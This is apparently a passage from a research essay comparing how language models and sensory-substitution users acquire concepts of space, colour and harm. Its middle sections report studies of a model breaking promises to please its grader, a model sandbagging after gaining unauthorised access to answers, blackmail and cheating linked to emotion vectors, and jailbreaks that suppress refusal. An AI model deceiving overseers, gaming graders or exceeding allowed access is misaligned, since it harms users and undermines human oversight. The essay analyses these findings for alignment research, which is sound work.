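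*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that positive emotional framing led seven models to rate acts as more acceptable, while negative framing had the opposite effect. Framing reversed up to 20% of judgments about whether a claim was reasonable, with more capable models less affected. The experiments with foreign languages suggest that framing affects people's judgments too, so an unstable verdict doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the concept.

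A model's stated reasons may also have little connection with its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models using a psychological scale that runs from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Unlike those of human adults, the models' explanations were concentrated in the top two stages. Some models gave these explanations for choices that belonged to a lower stage. Such justifications are common in print, so a model could learn to write them without using them to decide anything. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out what it does use.

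### Concepts of harm and emotion inside models

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an internal state that accompanies refusal might represent harm or only refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for a difference between the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn.

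The informative cases were those where a model mistakenly complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. In these cases, the states at the first point mostly grouped requests by whether they were harmful, whatever the model did next, while the states at the second point grouped them by whether the model would refuse.

The researchers then changed the states. They calculated a harmfulness direction,

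v = average state for harmful requests − average state for harmless requests,

and added a multiple of v to the model's state while it processed a harmless request. This is called steering. It made the models refuse harmless requests, but so did steering with a direction calculated for refusal. To tell the two apart, the researchers added a question to the request, asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

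Changing the harmfulness state changed both what the models did and how they classified the request, while changing the refusal state mainly changed what they did. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, seem to suppress refusal without changing the classification. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a detector that reads the harmfulness state directly. With Qwen2, it correctly identified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, identified 17.8%.

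It is less certain that the harmfulness state represents what people mean by "harm". Its direction came from requests already sorted into harmful and harmless, so it may instead represent the sorts of requests that developers want models to refuse. Zhao and colleagues add in their longer summary that the direction may vary between kinds of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. People also apply "harm" to things as different as poisoning and slander, so this variation isn't necessarily a defect. The researchers studied only models trained to follow instructions, so we can't tell from their results whether text alone would have produced the same concept.

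Emotion words offer a closer comparison with affect. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters experiencing that emotion. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's internal states over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average for all emotions.

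The main dimension along which the emotion vectors varied correlated .81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and another dimension correlated .66 with their ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since even simple word vectors might show a similar pattern. Their more important question was whether the vectors influence what the model does.

They described 64 activities and had the model choose between every pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players, for each activity. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale,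 if two activities had equal scores, the chance of the model choosing the steered one would go from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile".

Steering may have changed how the model interpreted an activity rather than what it preferred. If the "hostile" vector makes "help a neighbour" seem like part of an ugly quarrel, the model could reject the activity without any change in its preferences. But Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors affect behaviour in more realistic tests, including how often the model cheats on tasks or uses blackmail.

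They call these states functional emotions and say that these don't imply any feeling. The vectors also differ from a person's emotions in how long they last. They mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the words being read or written, while a grieving person usually goes on grieving when the subject changes. The model can look back at earlier text, though, so it could track an emotion without a lasting internal state.

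### "Harm" in one medical request

In one test prompt, an imaginary user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and wants help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg.

For *structure*, the model has to place the larger dose near "overdose" and "liver damage" and the smaller one near ordinary pain relief. It also has to separate harm from unpleasantness, since an injection can hurt without doing harm and this user may be dying despite feeling wonderful. The "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose in the model's later layers, so the state depended on what the dose meant for the user rather than on the user's cheerful tone. This is good evidence of structure, but "terrified" isn't the same concept as "harm", and nobody reported results for the harmfulness direction on this prompt.

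*Reference* is harder to establish. The harm here is damage to a particular person's liver, and the model's only information about it comes from the user's message. If models belong to a language community, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest they might, the model's "liver damage" can refer to what doctors mean by the term. Philosophers who tie representation to function could add that a chatbot designed to advise patients has a function that depends on the state of the user's liver, not only on which word comes next. The chatbot would fail at that function if it reassured this user, however fluently.

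That argument is stronger for a chatbot whose developers check what happened to patients than for one whose raters only read its replies. "Harm" also raises a difficulty that "liver" doesn't. Non-experts can leave it to doctors to say what counts as liver damage. But suppose a dying patient wants a dose that will relieve severe pain but may shorten their life. Doctors can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to decide whether a shorter, less painful life is a harm. A model can't inherit a settled reference for "harm" in such a case if the speakers it learned from still disagree. It can still take part in the argument if it represents the reasons on each side.

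*Role in action* concerns what the model does with the concept. In the overdose example, a concept of harm that led only to refusal would leave the user in danger, because they need to hear that feeling well doesn't mean they are safe and that they should get emergency help at once.

If the model does give the warning, it might do so because the warning protects the user or because graders reward warnings about overdoses. The words would be the same either way, so to tell which reason is right, researchers would need a case where the grader and the people the model serves want different things.

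### When the grader wants something else

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested whether a model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers during training, would reward. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

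The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and OpenAI's leaders want. Telling the model directly could have made it suspect a test. One copy was trained on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and another on documents saying the reverse. The researchers gave the two authorities opposite preferences because, in preliminary experiments, models had assumed that one authority would share another's preferences.

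In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail to complete a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second at the early stage, and nearly 70 times as high at the late stage. The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the documents about a ruthless grader didn't create the behaviour. The documents about an honest grader nearly stopped it. The model could keep promises, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, even when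 the company's leaders wanted the opposite.

A test that involved falsifying official reports gave a similar result, as did tests of harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or EU law. The pattern changed much less when two authorities other than the grader disagreed, which suggests that the model wasn't simply getting better at absorbing documents. But the increase was uncertain on some tasks, and these versions had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives a model before release.

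In one late transcript, the model recalled that the leaders treat a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and broke the promise. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, so it is weak evidence of how often models reason this way. But a failure to understand deception is an unlikely explanation, because the model correctly applied the word to what it was planning to do.

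A model can learn an accurate concept in training but give it the wrong role in its decisions. Predicting text rewards a model for recognising broken promises, because people react to them in predictable ways. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and recognising broken promises can help a model avoid dishonesty that the grader punishes or get away with dishonesty that the grader misses. Suppose two systems have the same concept of a broken promise, and both calculate that breaking a promise gives a 90% chance of passing a test, while keeping it gives none. Both assign 10 points to passing, but one subtracts 20 for a broken promise and the other subtracts 2. Breaking the promise scores 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 for the first system, which therefore keeps it, and 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 for the second, which breaks it. Language models needn't do this calculation, but the example shows why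 testing whether a model understands a concept can't reveal how much weight the concept has in its decisions.

Better knowledge can make misconduct more effective. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to a task's correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". To do that, it needed a fairly good idea of what people find suspicious. People, too, can know what others condemn without being much moved by it, as with the offenders with psychopathy who could sort moral wrongs.

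Betley and colleagues (2025) and Qi and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one area can lead to bad behaviour in many others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such training mostly alters the refusal signal, which is shared across subjects, rather than the more specific representations of harm. In their own experiments, models they had fine-tuned to accept harmful requests still classified those requests as harmful. This explanation fits a model that stops refusing better than one that gives harmful advice in response to an innocent question, because the second behaviour would require a change in what the model aims to do.

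### What knowing about values is worth

These findings bear on an older dispute about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warned that a superintelligent machine would do what it was programmed to do, which might not match what people intended. For example, a system told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. Its programmers would have wanted to rule that out, but nobody could list every such action in advance.

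In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong that language models had made part of this problem easier. His post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, says that an AI might understand human values, might give people a usable way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and might care about producing the good ones. Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had never doubted that an AI could understand human values, and had always thought it would be difficult to make one care. But he argued that they had also expected trouble getting a usable way to judge outcomes. He didn't argue that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, but he thought it was close to providing a way to identify them, since anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a sensible judgment.

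Machidon and colleagues' results partly support him, since leading models now match the majority's verdict on most everyday cases. The models' different reasons would matter if they led to different verdicts from people's on unfamiliar cases. For example, a model that rates breaking a promise as wrong mainly because it is disrespectful might rate it as acceptable when the other person will never find out.

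People on MIRI's side reply that the hard part was always getting something as complicated as human values into an AI's preferences rather than its knowledge. They expect any sufficiently intelligent system to learn to predict people's judgments. One critic of Barnett's argument compared asking GPT-4 what is good to writing a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers, which might produce good advice but wouldn't solve alignment.

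The comparison is a little unfair. A stranger on the phone would know nothing about the situation and couldn't follow a plan too complicated for people to understand. A language model's knowledge of values is part of the same system that makes the plan, so it could in principle assess every step. The remaining problem is making that assessment control the plan. In Højmark and colleagues' transcript, a model assesses its act correctly and goes ahead anyway.

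Using a model as a judge also becomes riskier as the planner gets better at searching. Suppose the judge mistakes a terrible plan for an excellent one once in 10,000 cases. Someone who asks about ten plans will probably never see the error. A system that generates a million plans and carries out the one with the highest score has about 100 such errors to choose from. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgment, and he seems right about ordinary advice, but people don't usually face a search that picks out the very cases they misjudge.

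Defenders of MIRI's view also argue that learning corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad goals. A mistaken theory of chemistry leads to failed predictions, but a system with an unwelcome goal can still predict chemistry well. Their opponents answer that training can correct goals too, by penalising a model whenever it behaves badly and making finer corrections as it improves. Penalties can do this, but only for behaviour that the grader detects. If honest behaviour and pleasing the grader always coincide during training, both earn the same reward. The o3 experiment shows that training for capabilities can lead a model to please the grader rather than behave honestly, but it doesn't show how far safety training would have changed that.

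*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AI systems with unfamiliar motivations might still be reliable enough in practice, but that it would be extremely dangerous to depend on such motivations to stop AIs smarter than people from seeking power over humans. A chatbot that warns about a Tylenol overdose only because graders like warnings may serve patients well as long as the graders can recognise good advice and reward it. The same motive gives no protection when an AI's plans are too complicated for the graders to judge.

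## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A text-trained model and a person using a sensory substitution device both learn about the visible world without ordinary sight, but under very different conditions. Six differences affect whether the person's success is evidence about the model.

| | Device user | Text-trained model | Which way the difference cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | A camera, whose signal follows the scene by a fixed rule | Sentences that people chose to write | Against the model on what people leave unsaid, in its favour on concepts and quantity |
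| What the learner already has | An evolved brain, other senses and a language | A design and nearly random weights | Against the model |
| Acting and seeing the result | Moves the camera and feels the signal change | Does not act during pre-training | Against the model, mainly for space |
| What training aims at | Finding and recognising things | Predicting the next token | Against the model, wherever it can predict well without knowing about the thing |
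| Feeling | Already there, though not attached to the new signal | None known | Against the model, mainly for pain and harm |
| Check on success | Touching the thing, or someone's correction | The token that came next | Against the model, because a writer's mistake counts as correct |

### What people leave unsaid

A TVSS camera transmits the outline of any cup in front of it, but a cup appears in a text only if the writer had a reason to mention it. Researchers use the term "reporting bias" for the mismatch between how common something is and how often people mention it. Bisk and colleagues attribute it mainly to the perceptions that people share.

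Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, measured the bias for colour. They asked people how often 521 common objects come in each of 11 colours, then counted how often a colour word came directly before each object's name in Google's collection of scanned books. "Green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana". Writers mentioned colour less often for objects whose colour was more predictable.

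| Type of object | Mentions that include a colour |
|---|---|
| One typical colour, such as carrots | 5.6% |
| Two to four typical colours, such as apples | 9.7% |
| Any colour, such as shirts | 20.3% |

For objects with one typical colour, the answers of language models of the time correlated more strongly with the book counts (.63) than with people's ratings (.40). Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits models trained only on text.

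Results from larger models soon cast doubt on that conclusion. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested several sizes of GPT-3, a text-only model, on the same objects after showing it five worked examples. The results below are for objects with one typical colour. The model sizes are third-party estimates because OpenAI did not publish them.

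| Source of the answer | Named the typical colour |
|---|---|
| Most frequent colour in the books | 44% |
| GPT-3 with 0.35 billion weights | 20% |
| GPT-3 with 1.3 billion weights | 32% |
| GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights | 54% |
| GPT-3 with 175 billion weights | 82% |

A model that copied the most common phrase would have stayed near 44%. The largest version's answers also followed people's ratings more closely than they followed the book counts, while the smaller versions' answers were closer to the counts. Liu and colleagues allow that large models may have memorised longer passages that state an object's colour, or learned that writers use "most" when they describe what is typical. Either way, the information was in the text. Reporting bias makes some facts rare and simple counts misleading, but a large enough model can still learn those facts if somebody wrote them down.

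### What text supplies that a camera doesn't

TVSS users had to work out which of the 400 points belonged to which object, and could take 15 minutes to identify a new object. The sentence "the telephone is behind the cup" already names two objects and states how they are arranged. Text also gives reasons that no camera could convey, such as why stop signs are red.

Text-trained models also get far more examples than people do. The users of The vOICe who took the eye test had trained for an average of 73 hours, enough for about 250,000 one-second soundscapes. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, and that a large language model trains on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many.

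But words carry much less detail. By the estimates Xie and Alanwar collect, speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, while the eye sends the brain roughly 10 million. A model is therefore better placed than the device user to learn which kinds of things exist and what people say about them, but worse placed to learn exactly how any one scene is laid out.

### What the reader of a description brings

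On the reading account, a device gives its user a new way to access what they already know about things like cups, whereas a text-trained model has to learn about cups and learn the code from the same sentences.

An experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues helps separate what a description contains from what its reader adds. They replaced photographs of places with written descriptions that gave distances and directions, such as an altar 25 metres ahead with chairs immediately in front. Six models and 800 people read the descriptions and said where they would sit, or how they would guide a blind person through the place. The researchers compared these answers with those of people who had seen the photographs. A score of 0 meant an answer was as close to the photograph viewers' answers as those were to one another, and 1 meant it was as far off as a description of a different picture.

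People who had only the text scored 0.11 on average, while the models scored 0.22. The descriptions therefore contained much of the necessary information, and people made better use of it, presumably because they had years of experience sitting down and walking around. The models had also learned from pictures, but evidently this did not give them everything the human readers brought to the text. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may change.

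### Learning from images

A fixed rule links a photograph to the scene, as it does a device's signal. Models that learn from photographs therefore get their information in a way more like the device user's than text-only models do, and this helps with colour. Paik and colleagues trained a small program to estimate objects' colours from the internal states of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned pictures. The program's estimates correlated .64 with people's ratings, compared with .55 for the best text-only model in the same test.

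However, people still choose what to photograph and write in the caption. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web pictures. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation shown in the picture, and another 0.1% mention that something is absent. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%.

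In one test, versions of CLIP trained on LAION had to choose whether one household object was on, under, left of or right of another. They scored between 26% and 31%, while guessing would give 25%. Larger versions did no better, and neither did one trained with captions translated from other languages.

Size helped with typical colours but not with spatial relations, perhaps because colours transfer more easily from one case to another. Kamath and colleagues point out that black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, whereas the moment before a game looks nothing like the moment before an exam. Other researchers blame CLIP's training task, matching pictures with captions, which a model can often do without learning what "left" means.

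People can put the missing information into words when asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs using one of several sets of instructions. With the usual instructions, two captions said that something was absent and two mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Most of the leading commercial models of 2024 scored above 90% on the spatial test, though no model scored above 65% on negation. Their developers haven't published the training data, so we can't tell whether better captions made the difference.

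Training on images also seems to change a model's knowledge of words only slightly. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used text questions to compared seven text-only models with versions that developers had trained further on images. A model might read a description of a scene with a dog in it, then answer a question that called the dog an "animal". The version with visual training did better in six of the seven pairs. But when asked directly whether a dog is an animal, both models in most pairs did about equally well, and the arrangement of concepts inside the models had hardly changed (the correlations were .95 or higher). Qin and colleagues concluded that visual training helps a model use what it already knows about categories.

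*Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models and versions of them further trained on images predict the brain activity of people reading. Fifty-two people read 148 sentences in a scanner, and three such pairs of models processed the same sentences. Visual training made practically no difference overall. In two pairs, the visually trained model did relatively better on more visual sentences, but this accounted for less than 3% of the variation between sentences. The third pair showed no such pattern, possibly because its developers had changed the original model less when they added images.

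The changes in both studies were therefore limited. For categories, the reason may be that text had already taught the models enough, since someone can learn that dogs are animals without seeing a dog.

### Choosing where to look

Device users learn partly by moving the camera themselves. Models that control a viewpoint can now do something similar, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well in *Seeking in Space*. They placed 23 models in scans of real rooms and asked questions the models could not answer from the starting view, such as how far apart two objects were. A model could make up to 40 moves, and after each one it received a new picture and a written record of how far it had travelled and turned. This record supplies the information that Briscoe thinks device users get from sensing where their limbs are.

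The researchers compared each model's score with its scores on the same questions after a random route and after the shortest route past the evidence.

| Model | Random route | Own route | Ideal route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70 | 74 | 86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | 69 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56 | 45 | 75 |
| VST-7B-RL, trained for spatial tasks | 32 | 31 | 34 |

The two strongest models explored purposefully. Their lead over the random route looks small because a model that explored for itself kept only its starting view and eight most recent pictures, while a model given a random route saw all the pictures together. When both had the same limit, the strongest models beat the random route by 12 to 26 points. People given the ideal views scored 83, so the best models were at least as good at reasoning from the right pictures. The experiment didn't test how people explore on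 their own, so it doesn't show whether they would have found the evidence more efficiently.

Slightly older models had more trouble. In *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 scored 57% on spatial tasks when given a record of someone else's exploration and 46% when it had to explore for itself. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 61% to 57%. The models also took at least 14 steps to cover what a simple program covered in about nine. When the researchers moved objects, the models often kept reporting the old positions even after seeing the new ones, especially when they worked from pictures rather than text.

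These experiments test what a model does with its weights fixed. Exploring with the TVSS also changed the user, who recognised things faster after hours of practice. Researchers have to train a model on actions to find out whether action changes what the model represents.

### Learning from what actions do

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned language models on written sequences of valid actions for planning problems. The models came to represent which actions were valid and some facts about the current situation. They recovered the rules of the problem more accurately when the training sequences covered a wider range of situations, for example by including random moves. The models only read about these actions, so the result fits Briscoe's view that action matters for the information it provides. It doesn't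 show that reading can replace action in a real room, where far more can vary than in a planning problem.

Learning from reward is a less direct way to discover what actions do. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that reward teaches a model which actions lead to reward but little about how those actions affect the environment. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and then receives a single pass or fail, which contains at most one bit of information. If the agent also has to predict what it will observe after each step, it has 30 more chances to learn that it was wrong. Lu and colleagues add this kind of prediction to reward training. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its predictions match what happened. This improved the model's performance on two sets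 of tasks, although the researchers never rewarded it for completing them.

Developers now take models that already handle pictures and words and train them to control robots, which makes robots the closest match to a device user who moves. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) reports that this training makes models largely lose their original abilities with pictures and language. However, *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found that it barely changed the share of a model's internal components that stand for recognisable concepts. Both findings could be right, because a model trained only to produce movements may keep its concepts but lose the ability to talk about them. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), it is unclear whether robot models use their earlier knowledge when they choose an action.

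A robot may even learn to ignore words. In experiments by Xie and Alanwar, a program controlling a robot did the correct task in 97% of trials when only the instruction indicated which task that was. When the researchers changed the instruction in scenes whose layout had always indicated the task during training, the program followed the new instruction in none of the trials. A different kind of program followed it in 28%. The first program had perception, action and language, but its training did not require it to connect the instruction with the task when the layout was enough. What a learner has to do to succeed can matter as much as which channels it has.

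### Reward and approval

Feedback gives a model a better goal than predicting the next token. Some feedback, such as automatic tests of code, also provides a better check, one fairly similar to a device user reaching for a cup and finding it.

But feedback also introduces a problem that pre-training doesn't have. In pre-training, the model predicts fixed text, such as the next word of an old newspaper article, so it can't score better by impressing anyone. A grader's approval does depend on the impression an answer makes, so training can reward the appearance of success. The o3 experiment showed how strongly a model's honesty can come to depend on its prediction of what the grader wants. Device users may want to please an experimenter too, but they also want to succeed at the task itself, such as finding the cup.

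The scoring in the room experiment illustrates how a gap can open between the score and the thing it is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues had removed the evidence for some questions, so the right response was that nobody could tell. A model that declined any other question got nothing. Suppose a model has looked and found no evidence for a question with four options, and let q be the probability that the researchers removed it. Declining is worth q points on average, and guessing is worth

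(1 − q) × ¼.

Guessing scores better whenever q is below 0.2. Claude Opus 5.5 answered every question, including those without evidence. The experiment can't show whether it was guessing for points or believed its answers. But using the same scoring in training would teach models to guess, whereas someone who reaches for a cup that isn't there finds out they were wrong.

Giving a model images, tools and feedback doesn't remove the difference in feeling between it and the user of a sensory substitution device. Reward in training is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, and a higher number isn't evidence of pleasure. Images, tools and feedback also don't give the model the device user's evolved brain or a body that it has to protect.

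### The closest human parallel for each kind of word

For words about shape and space, such as "square" and "behind", the device user is the closest parallel to a model, but only if the model receives pictures and can choose its view. A text-only model has no signal that changes in response to its own movement. When developers add pictures to a model already trained on text, the new signal connects to what the model learned from text, roughly as the device's signal connects to what a blind user learned by touch. The parallel is imperfect because the user had touched actual squares.

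People born blind are a better comparison to a text-only model when it comes to colour words, since both learn about colour from what others say. Xie and Alanwar also draw this parallel. It works well for how colours relate to one another and what purposes they serve, but less well for the colours of particular things, which large models can name more reliably than people born blind. It no longer holds once a model learns from photographs, which carry information about colour that blind people never receive.

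No single comparison covers every kind of harm. For physical injury, the closest human parallel to a model is people who have never felt pain, because they also learn from others which events hurt and how badly. But they have felt other kinds of distress, so their success at judging pain from descriptions is stronger evidence that a model could learn how severe injuries are than that it could learn to care about them. The comparison also helps little with insults, broken promises and unfair punishments. Offenders with psychopathy who can classify moral wrongs may be a closer comparison for whether such knowledge restrains a model's behavior, although they can feel pain themselves.
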